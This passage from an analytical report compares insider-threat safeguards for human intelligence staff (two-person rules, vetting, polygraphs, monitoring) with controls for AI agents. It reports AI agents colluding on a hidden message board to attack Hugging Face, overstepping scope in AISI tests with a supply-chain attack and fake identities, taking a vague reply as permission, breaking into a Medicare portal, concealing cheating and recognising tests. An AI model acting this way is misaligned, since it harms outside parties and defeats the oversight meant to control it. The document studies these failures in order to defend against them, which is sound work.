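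More than eight years after Alexander's announcement, the NSA had not fully applied the rule even to its machine rooms. It may have made progress despite the repeated entry, because a recommendation can stay open until the last site complies. None of these reports measured whether the rule had prevented a theft. The reforms as a whole did not stop the hoarders quickly, since Pho was still taking files home in March 2015 and Martin continued until August 2016.

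### How extra guards can weaken security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons:

- *Common-mode error*: one fault can disable several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.
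- *Social shirking*: people may do less because they expect someone else to catch the problem.
- *Overcompensation*: people who feel safer may take more risks.

Adding guards can make a vault less secure, because each guard is another insider. If each guard can open the vault alone and independently has a 1% chance of defecting, the risk that at least one defects is 1% with one guard and about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) with ten.

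A two-person rule largely avoids this problem because the second person can veto an action but cannot steal anything alone. This is the best reply to Sagan, and it matters because most of the known thieves worked alone. Williams and, on the prosecution's account, Schulte copied the tools without help. An effective requirement for a second person at the moment of copying would have made both thefts harder.

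A two-person rule is weaker when the second operator doesn't check requests carefully. Snowden asked several colleagues for their credentials, according to the House Intelligence Committee, and at least some seem to have shared them. A second operator who knows and likes the first may approve a request because refusing would be rude. Two people who see each other every day also have little reason to expect a betrayal on any given day.

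*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports two experiments on shirking, in which people juggled several tasks, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some did this alone and others with a partner, and the experimenters told some of those with partners that only the team's performance would count. The subtitle gives the lesson as "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye". A laboratory task is very different from work in an intelligence agency, but checking a system that is nearly always right would be about as boring in both.

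*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. This is evidence that his argument is coherent, but a simulation can only work out the consequences of its assumptions about how guards behave.

Agencies can reduce shirking by making each person answer for their own approvals, changing the pairs often, and sending deliberately wrong requests to see who approves them. Each of these measures takes time and erodes goodwill, which may be why two-person rules are much harder to maintain than to announce.

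### How often both people would defect

The value of a second person depends on how independent that person is of the first. Suppose each has probability *p* of defecting in a given year. If the two are independent, the chance that both defect is *p* × *p*, or *p*². If they share causes of defection, the chance is higher:

P(both defect) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two defections. It is 0 when the two people defect independently, and 1 when they always defect together or not at all. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance is the joint probability minus *p*², and *r* is the covariance divided by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of each defection.

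The table uses an invented value of 1% for *p*. The last column gives the chance that the second person defects if the first has, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both defect | Chance that the second defects if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% |

If the two operators are independent, the rule reduces the risk a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. Even a fairly low correlation between them removes most of that protection. At a correlation of 0.1, the rule reduces the risk only about ninefold. At 0.9, the agency pays for two operators and removes only about a tenth of the risk.

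Two human operators are not fully independent of each other. Walker recruited a friend from the Navy, who kept supplying him with secrets after Walker retired. In 2014 the US Air Force found that nearly half the missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known of the cheating. These officers were supposed to check each other, and many of them had broken a rule together, though cheating on a test is far less serious than launching a missile without orders.

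The formula covers only pairs in which both partners defect, but an honest partner can also let a wrong act through by missing it. If the first person defects with a probability of 1% and an honest partner unknowingly approves half of all wrong requests, the wrong act succeeds with a probability of 0.5%, about the same as for a pair with a correlation of 0.5. An agency therefore needs a partner who is independent and able to see what is wrong.

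### Pairing one AI agent with another

The easiest partner to provide for an AI operator is a second instance of the same model, because the agency already has the weights and the copy can review a command in seconds. The copy also understands the work as well as the first instance does, so it meets the rule's requirement for a qualified partner better than many people would.

It is doubtful that a second instance of the same model is an independent check, because both instances share any fault in the weights, as in the example of the twenty compartments. Their failures need not be perfectly correlated, because they have different instructions and see different material. An instance told to look for sabotage may catch an action that an instance focused on finishing a task would take. But an agency can't assume this will happen, especially with a fault it hasn't yet discovered.

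Instances can also come to share a fault while they work. A prompt injection that misleads the operator may also mislead the reviewer if the operator passes on the file that contains it. The agency could show the reviewer only the proposed command, but without the file the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the command makes sense. It might be better to have separate software remove or mark untrusted text before the reviewer sees it, though such a filter can't be relied on to catch everything.

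In one method from *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2023), one instance of GPT-4 wrote code and another checked it for hidden sabotage, while the experimenters used several techniques to stop the two from colluding. An agency could do something similar by planting sabotage in the work the reviewer checks. If the reviewer cannot tell planted sabotage from real sabotage, it cannot approve the real cases without also approving planted ones and failing the test. The test works less well if the reviewer can recognise its own model's style or has some signal to look for.

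A model from a different developer is likely to be a more independent partner, but probably less independent than the different brand suggests, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers differed.

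*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports compatible results: models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. This is a problem for an agency that wants to pair two strong models from different companies.

Both studies measured wrong answers to test questions, not defection. Wrong answers are failures of ability, and two models might share many of them without sharing a tendency to leak exploits, so no figure from these studies can serve as *r* in the formula. The studies are more directly relevant to honest mistakes, such as both models failing to notice that a target belongs to a hospital. They also give a reason to doubt that deliberate misconduct would be independent between two models, but an agency would still have to test each pair on tasks close to its own.

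### What hundreds of agents did together

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the clearest evidence so far that AI agents can misbehave jointly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

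If the agents had acted independently, and each had been unlikely to attack an outside company, 700 of them would not have done so in the same few days. Given that one agent had joined, the chance that another chosen at random had also joined was about 58% (699 of the other 1,199). When *p* is very small, this conditional chance is nearly equal to *r* in the formula, so on this reading the incident corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6.

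That number is only an illustration. It comes from a single incident that became known because so many agents took part, and including cases in which one agent misbehaved alone would lower the estimate. OpenAI had also reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, and the agents had no instruction to check one another. An agent asked to approve or refuse another agent's attack might have behaved differently from one that came across it on a message board. About 500 agents did not join, which suggests that even agents in the same evaluation can act differently.

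The message board could undermine a two-person rule because agents that can talk freely may persuade one another, pass on a bad plan or settle on a shared reading of their orders. A reviewing agent should therefore receive the operator's requests through a narrow channel that the agency controls and records, and have no other contact with the operator.

### Pairing a person with an agent

Few causes could make both a person and an AI model defect. They do not share the same training, and text that hijacks a model will not usually work on a human reader. Their defections are probably less correlated than those of any other possible pair, and for an irreversible act this pairing comes closest to what the designers of the original rule intended.

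The human reviewer may still be a poor check. The agent usually writes the explanation that the reviewer reads, and it can leave out whatever would cause alarm. The reviewer may also lack the skill to judge an unfamiliar command, or may approve out of habit after seeing the agent be right many times. To limit this, the software around the agent can show the reviewer the exact command and its target, taken from the system rather than the agent's summary.

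The software must also withhold the credential until the approval arrives, because an agent told to wait can misread or ignore the instruction. If the agent's own account can complete the act, the agency still has one-person control in practice despite its rule, much as it did with the unlocked racks.

An agent can also check a human administrator. It is available at any hour and has no friendship with the administrator to protect. If Trenchant had required a reviewing agent to approve each copy to a portable drive, Williams would have had to convince it, and his seniority might have counted for less than it did with the staff who reported to him. But he had "super user" rights, and an executive who can change the agent's instructions or switch it off can still act alone. Changing the instructions or switching off the agent therefore needs a second person's approval too.

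### The problem of speed

AI agents act faster than people can review their actions. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to review each, a single agent needs ten reviewers working at once. Keeping ten reviewers on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take 42 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. A hundred agents would need 1,000 reviewers at any moment, which is about the number of system administrators the NSA had in 2013.

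The agent would also lose most of its speed. Even with reviewers ready, each action would wait a minute for approval, so an agent that must see the result of one command before choosing the next could take only about 60 actions an hour.

An agency could compromise by reviewing only acts that nobody can undo, such as deleting data on a foreign system or using a zero-day exploit for the first time. If these make up 1% of an agent's 600 actions an hour, it would need six reviews an hour. One person could spend ten minutes on each, or cover ten agents at one minute per review. The agency would have a real check on its most dangerous acts and could probably afford the reviewers.

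But the other 594 actions an hour, or 4,752 in an eight-hour day, go ahead with no second party. Snowden's theft consisted largely of ordinary acts of this kind. Opening a file or copying it to another folder seems reversible, but nobody can recover a copy once it has left the agency's control. An agent could assemble a whole collection of files without review and need approval only for the final transfer, if the rule covers that transfer at all. This is especially awkward for an AI operator because it routinely sends data and tools to outside machines as part of its job.

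Someone also has to decide which acts belong to the 1%. If the agent labels its own actions, it can call an irreversible act routine, dishonestly or by mistake, and the act will escape review. Fixed rules in separate software are harder to evade, but they will miss acts that whoever wrote them did not foresee. For example, a command that restarts a machine may be harmless in an office but do irreversible damage in a power station.

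The reviewer also lacks context. Each of the six requests an hour arrives without the hundred or so actions that led up to it, and a final step can look reasonable even when the whole plan does not. An agent might also split a forbidden act into small permitted steps, none of which triggers a review. A reviewer with ten minutes per request could read the earlier actions, but one covering ten agents would not have time.

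Few people stay alert when wrong requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles six an hour, eight hours a day, would meet a wrong one about once in 208 working days, or roughly once a year. Planted test requests would help here as well, because they would give the reviewer something to find more often.

An agency could have an AI model from another developer check every action and a person check the irreversible ones. The AI reviewer would see the whole sequence of actions and could send a suspicious series of small steps to the person. Using both checks seems better than using either alone, as long as the agency does not treat the AI reviewer as fully independent. The reviewer's mistakes would mainly affect the 99% of actions that no person sees.

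Some planned AI operators would be unable to get a second party's approval during a mission. The Army wants its ECHOTRIBBLE agents, for example, to report back as little as possible, and an agent that is out of contact cannot ask for approval. Two people could still authorise its release, as they do with a missile, but they would be approving in advance every choice it might make in a network that neither of them has fully seen.

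## Vetting and monitoring: judging whether an operator can be trusted

Compartments and two-person rules apply to every operator, but agencies also try to judge which operators they can trust. They vet people before giving them access and at intervals afterwards, and they monitor what people do on their networks. Defectors are rare and usually look much like everyone else, so vetting and monitoring miss some of them and cast suspicion on many loyal staff. An AI model is far easier to examine than a person, but some models can tell that they are being tested.

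### How American agencies vet people

A candidate for a Top Secret clearance fills in a form about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records and interview people who know the candidate. They may find a weakness that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, such as a large debt, or discover that the candidate lied about such a weakness.

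An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. The current federal rules, from 2017, contain 13 guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, crime and past handling of secrets. The adjudicator judges how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur, so two careful adjudicators can disagree about the same file.

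The NSA, the CIA and some other agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the reactions whether the person is lying.

For decades, agencies reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mostly on self-reporting in between. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, computers continually check cleared staff against criminal, terrorism, financial and public records. The security office can now learn of an arrest within days. But these checks only detect events that leave a public or financial record, so they would probably have missed both Snowden's quarrel over the software patch and Schulte's feud with a colleague.

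### Snowden's favourable record

Snowden passed vetting several times. According to the House Intelligence Committee, a University of Maryland research centre sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance in 2005. The only negative item investigators found was that one woman did not recommend him for access to secrets. His counsellor recommended him without reservations. After a favourable investigation, he passed a polygraph and started work at the centre's reception desk.

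Snowden took another polygraph when he moved to the NSA's Hawaii centre in early 2012. The first session was inconclusive, and he passed the second. He began his mass copying that July. These polygraph results come from a committee that Snowden's supporters called biased against him, according to The Intercept. If it was biased, it had little reason to invent results in his favour.

Snowden may have told the polygraph examiners the truth. He probably had nothing to hide in 2005, and he may not yet have decided to copy anything by early 2012. A polygraph examiner asks about the past and present, but the agency wants to know what someone will do years later.

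The 2011 renewal of his clearance was easier to get right. The CIA had refused him access the year before, yet the investigators reported nothing against him. They did not independently check his account of a past security violation, and they obtained character references only from the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. They might have learned about the six counselling sessions by calling his former CIA supervisors.

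### Looking for 10 spies among 10,000 employees

Even an employee who is already a spy is hard to detect by polygraph, because the examiner has to pick that person out from thousands of loyal colleagues. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review focused on the US Department of Energy's laboratories, uses a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The review describes 0.90 as higher than a real screening test could achieve.

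The agency must decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. The table gives the review's figures for a strict and a lenient setting, and the last two rows are derived from those figures.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
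| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the strict setting, the agency catches eight of the ten spies but has to investigate 1,606 people to find them. A doctor can often follow up a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but the National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. With the lenient setting, the agency wrongly suspects only 39 people but misses eight spies. A pass then means very little, because an employee who passes still has a 0.08% chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1% for an employee picked at random.

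This *base-rate problem* arises because spies are so rare. The strict setting wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees. The agency would have to cut that rate to 0.08%, 200 times lower, for spies to make up half of the people who fail while still catching eight of the ten.

Real screening is probably less accurate than this example suggests. The review drew on 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them staged crimes. An examiner investigating a missing file can ask about that file, but a screening examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed a secret, and even an honest person may be unsure of the answer.

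The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph probably deters some spies and gets others to confess, but found no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph than to a dummy machine they believe is real. It also warned that faith in the test could lead officials to relax other precautions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

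### Warning signs that nobody acts on

Colleagues often see more than a polygraph examiner does. But *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, found that organisations often fail to act on the warning signs they see. One of its cases is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Before the attack, fellow officers had heard him defend violent extremism and the FBI knew he had been emailing a preacher linked to al-Qaeda, but the Army still promoted him.

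Each person who notices something may have only part of the information, and reporting a colleague is unpleasant. A manager who makes a report may also lose a useful employee and end up in a dispute. The CIA's offices similarly failed to combine what each knew before the Vault 7 theft.

Hindsight can make the warning signs look clearer than they were. According to the House Intelligence Committee, one of Snowden's co-workers in Hawaii remembered him defending Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who had leaked secret documents to WikiLeaks. But employees are allowed to hold such opinions, and many people quarrel with managers without ever stealing anything. Martin and Mercer say specialists are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk. The base-rate problem therefore also applies to warning signs. These signs can justify a conversation or a closer look at someone's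 account, but rarely a dismissal.

### Vetting a model

An agency can test thousands of copies of an AI model, which it can't do with a human applicant. It can give each copy the tools and credentials it would have in service, arrange opportunities to misuse them, and count how many copies do. The result applies to every instance with the same weights, so the agency doesn't have to vet each one separately, but if it misjudges the model, it misjudges every instance.

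Suppose a model misuses its access in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misuse in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would have a smaller chance. Zero failures in 3,000 runs therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For large numbers of runs, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

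| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this could mean in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 2,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

Even a misuse rate of 0.1% may be too high for a busy agency. If its AI operators carried out 10,000 tasks a day, the clean record would be compatible with ten misuses of access a day.

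The test runs also have to resemble the work, because running one scenario 3,000 times reveals little about how the model would behave in a different one. The result applies to the model's weights together with the instructions, tools and memory that the testers used. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep changing an AI system's instructions until it behaves differently. An agency that makes such changes should test the model again, much as agencies keep checking people after hiring them under Trusted Workforce 2.0.

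The base rates for models are quite different from those for spies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that every model it examined had tried to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action that served the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

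An agency that vets models is therefore looking for something common, so a failed test is much less likely to be a false alarm. Testers who doubt the result can repeat the test, and a false alarm delays a project without ruining anyone's career. A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one.

Questioning a model is the closest equivalent of a polygraph interview, but it seems to have limited use. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models often didn't admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A record of what a model did is better evidence than its own account.

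### AISI's tests of unsanctioned action

The clearest published example of a model going beyond its orders during vetting is in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The report describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

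Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs among them, about nine each. As the first row of the table shows, nine runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. This is called a *supply-chain attack* because it reaches victims through software they already trust. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

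The percentages are a rough guide at best. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI's own mistakes also contributed to the overstepping. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how agents could use the open internet. These mistakes do not explain every case, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

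AISI later tested for the same behaviour in a simulation where no real system was at risk, again with the cyber classifiers off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

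Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified some attacks by saying that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them. A supervisor would have much the same reason to worry about a human operator who treated a vague answer as an order.

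OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. Socket has a commercial interest because it sells protection against supply-chain attacks, but its results do conflict with OpenAI's.

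Both sets of results could be correct, since the tests offered different temptations. A model might respect a named target and still attack outside software when it gets stuck. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to generalizing about a model's alignment from tests on mundane tasks. An agency considering Astra as an AI operator should give more weight to AISI's result, because that test was closer to the work the model would do in service.

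In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI saw in Astra. The model had in effect failed its vetting, and one decision kept every copy from the public, whereas an agency that rejects an unreliable applicant still has to judge the next one separately.

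But testers have to run a model to vet it, so a model that fails its tests has already run on somebody's computers, whereas an applicant who fails a background check never gets a login. The attacks in AISI's July incident took place during a test. The developer and the tester therefore need strong containment before they know whether the model is safe.

A judgement about a model also goes out of date quickly. By December 2026, AISI had tested another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network that AISI had expected to defeat every model released that year. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test measured skill and did not show whether the model would stay within its orders. But the result means that a judgement about how much harm an untrustworthy model could do may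 hold for only a few months.

### Whether models recognise tests

The 3,000-run calculation only works if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, but models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing them and people scored 0.92, on the same kind of accuracy index as the polygraph's 0.90. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models may do better.

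There were signs of such awareness in AISI's simulation too. Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the reply to its request for permission was probably automated. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, but still thought Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation (Help Net Security).

Awareness could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is checking, which would make it look too safe, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake, which would make the 29.2% figure too high. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as some did in Anthropic's incidents when they treated real companies as part of an exercise. For the July runs, AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

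Testing before deployment cannot catch an agent that recognises every test and never misbehaves in one, but nobody has shown that such an agent exists. Known models fall well short of that. Astra, for example, attacked out-of-scope targets in nearly three in ten runs of a simulation that it had some chance of recognising.

Testers can also make tests harder to recognize. An agency could build them from records of its own past operations, so that the material matched real work. AISI based its simulation on earlier incidents and considers this approach valuable, but says that how to find kinds of failure nobody has seen before remains unsolved. Researchers are also trying to detect misalignment in a model's internal activity, which doesn't require the model to misbehave during the test.

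Existing tests do have a serious gap. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, and the search ended in April 2026. The finding is evidence that researchers have not yet built such tests, but it does not show that they cannot.

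So a failed test is good evidence against a model, but a clean record is weaker evidence in its favour than the calculation suggests. How much weaker depends on how often the model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does. An agency therefore has to keep monitoring a model that has passed.

### What agencies record of people

In October 2011, after Manning's leak, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programmes. Standards issued the next year required agencies to monitor users on classified networks. A 2014 directive required the monitoring software to be able to capture user activity, including keystrokes, screen images, the contents of emails and chats, and the movement of files. It also required agencies to link these records to a particular user.

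Agencies were slow to apply the monitoring rules to all their networks. In 2016 the CIA still had no such monitoring on its developers' network, and it took a year to notice a theft from it. The CIA task force blamed "resource choices and cultural resistance" for the delay in extending monitoring to such networks. It thought monitoring could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it.

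Even complete monitoring cannot record what an employee remembers, says to a friend, or does with papers at home, where Pho and Martin kept them for years. It also does not reveal why someone opened a file, since an analyst preparing a briefing may open the same documents in the same order as a spy collecting them to pass on.

### What agencies could record of AI agents

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a human operator. The software that runs an instance's commands can save every instruction, every file the instance reads, every command and every result. An instance also has no home, and it can have private conversations only if the agency leaves it an unrecorded way to communicate.

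Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. In Anthropic's incidents, investigators could see that one model had noted its target was real and then carried on. A log of a person's keystrokes would rarely show what the person had noticed. Written reasoning may become less reliable evidence as models develop, and OpenAI has called for auditing methods that go beyond reading it.

If investigators saved the instance's inputs, they can also start a new instance from the same point, change one instruction and see whether it makes the same choice. Repeating this a hundred times could show whether a bad instruction or the model itself was the more likely cause. Investigators can't run a similar experiment to learn whether Snowden would still have leaked documents without the argument about the patch in July 2012.

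The record is complete only if the agency controls the software and keeps the logs out of the agent's reach. The record would be less useful for agents that share credentials, as the CIA's developers shared passwords, or that rarely report back, as the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE.

Reading the record is harder than making it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the simulated company network took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 55 million words. Much of this was probably the same text processed repeatedly, but if only a tenth of it was new, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 365 hours, or nine working weeks, to read the record of a single run.

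Agencies will therefore need software, including other AI models, to do most of the reading. OpenAI already monitors its models widely for misalignment, including in internal use, and says this takes substantial computing power (*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*). Automated review brings back the base-rate problem. A hundred agents that each take 600 actions an hour produce 1.44 million actions a day. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it will raise 1,440 false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy 30 analysts working eight-hour shifts, who might see a real case only once a month.

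An agency can reduce the load by having a second, slower model examine each alarm before a person does, though this helps less if the second check shares the first one's faults. It can also focus on events that should never happen, such as a connection from a closed network to an outside address, because an alarm about one is worth a person's time. Alarms about large file transfers, like those that hid Snowden's copying, are less useful because such transfers happen every day.

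There is little public evidence of how well a capable model would fare against people watching closely. In AISI's company network, automated software protected the computers, but no security team was on duty to respond to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove a model could evade a capable security team (Help Net Security).

### The Medicare portal

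In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal that held Medicare data. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly confirmed it that month, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI probably had a record of the agent's commands from the day of the break-in, but a log is useful only if a person or a program reads it and recognises the problem. For about two months, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew that anything was wrong, so neither could limit the damage. The government did not learn until September what OpenAI had found in August. An agency that hires a company to run its AI operators could face the same delay unless its contract gives it direct access to the logs.

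AISI found its own incident more quickly. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July an alarm about unusual data leaving a test system alerted its security team. The team stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits that the alarm came from general network monitoring and that a monitor designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner. It is now adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run.

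## Motive, punishment and permitted dissent

Agencies also try to influence what their staff want to do by threatening punishment, looking out for employees in trouble, and offering lawful ways to object. Each of these affects some motives more than others. For example, the threat of a long prison sentence may deter someone who wants money but do little to stop someone who expects prison and accepts it.

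### Why people defect

Counterintelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Coercion usually means that a foreign service threatens to reveal something shameful it has found. Ego covers the wish to feel important or to outwit an employer. The list has no separate category for grievance, which prosecutors said motivated Schulte.

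The balance of motives seems to have changed since the Cold War. The Washington Times (2008) reported counts by Katherine Herbig, who studied Americans known to have spied against their country. Before 1990, 77 of them acted solely or mainly for money and 22 for ideology. Of the 37 known to have spied since 1990, 10 acted mainly for money and 17 out of ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause. Herbig warned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend. Many spies also have mixed motives, and researchers who rely on public records can easily misjudge which mattered most.

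These counts cover spies, whose motives may differ from those of people who leak or hoard secrets. Williams clearly fits one of the four categories, since he sold exploits for cryptocurrency. Snowden may have acted from ideology, grievance or both. Pho fits no category if, as he said, he took files home to earn a better performance review.

### The critical path

A motive alone explains little, because many employees want money or dislike their managers and never steal anything. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, describe how a troubled employee may become a dangerous one. Their model has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

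- *Personal predispositions*, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary.
- *Stressors*, such as a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review.
- *Concerning behaviours* that colleagues can see, such as angry outbursts or security violations.
- *Problematic responses by the organisation*, which may ignore the behaviour or react so harshly that it makes things worse.

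Very few employees show all four, and good management or other help can still turn them back. Dismissal is especially risky. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure. They also describe a chief information officer who attacked his former company's network years after it fired him. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and angrily.

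The evidence for the model comes mostly from people who were caught. According to an unpublished analysis that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. But many loyal employees have such experiences too. Suppose half of them do, and an agency has 10 spies among 10,000 staff. The group with bad experiences would then include about 9 spies and 4,995 loyal employees, so each member would have about a 0.2% chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1% for an employee picked at random. A combination of several factors may be more informative, but researchers would need to compare defectors with similar people who stayed loyal to find out.

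Shaw and Sellers admit that the science is "in its infancy" and has not been shown to predict who will defect. Yet they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", a much stronger claim than their evidence can support. Shaw has since expanded the model to include stressors that affect a whole organisation or community, such as mergers and the Covid-19 pandemic. He has also helped develop scoring tools based on the model, so he has a stake in its success. The model seems most useful as a guide to helping someone who is already causing concern.

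In hindsight, Snowden and Schulte both fit the path. Snowden had a record of conflict at the CIA. After failing to get a more senior post there, he started what the House Intelligence Committee called "a controversial e-mail exchange with very senior officers." The quarrel over the software patch came shortly before his mass copying, and the NSA did not receive the CIA's warning in time. Schulte had feuded with a colleague, and his managers then warned him for restoring his own administrator rights after he lost them. The warning may have deepened his grievance, and an overlooked login left him the means to act on it.

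Williams fits less well. He later told the court about depression and burnout, but his company promoted him to general manager midway through his thefts, so it apparently saw little to worry about.

### How punishment is supposed to deter

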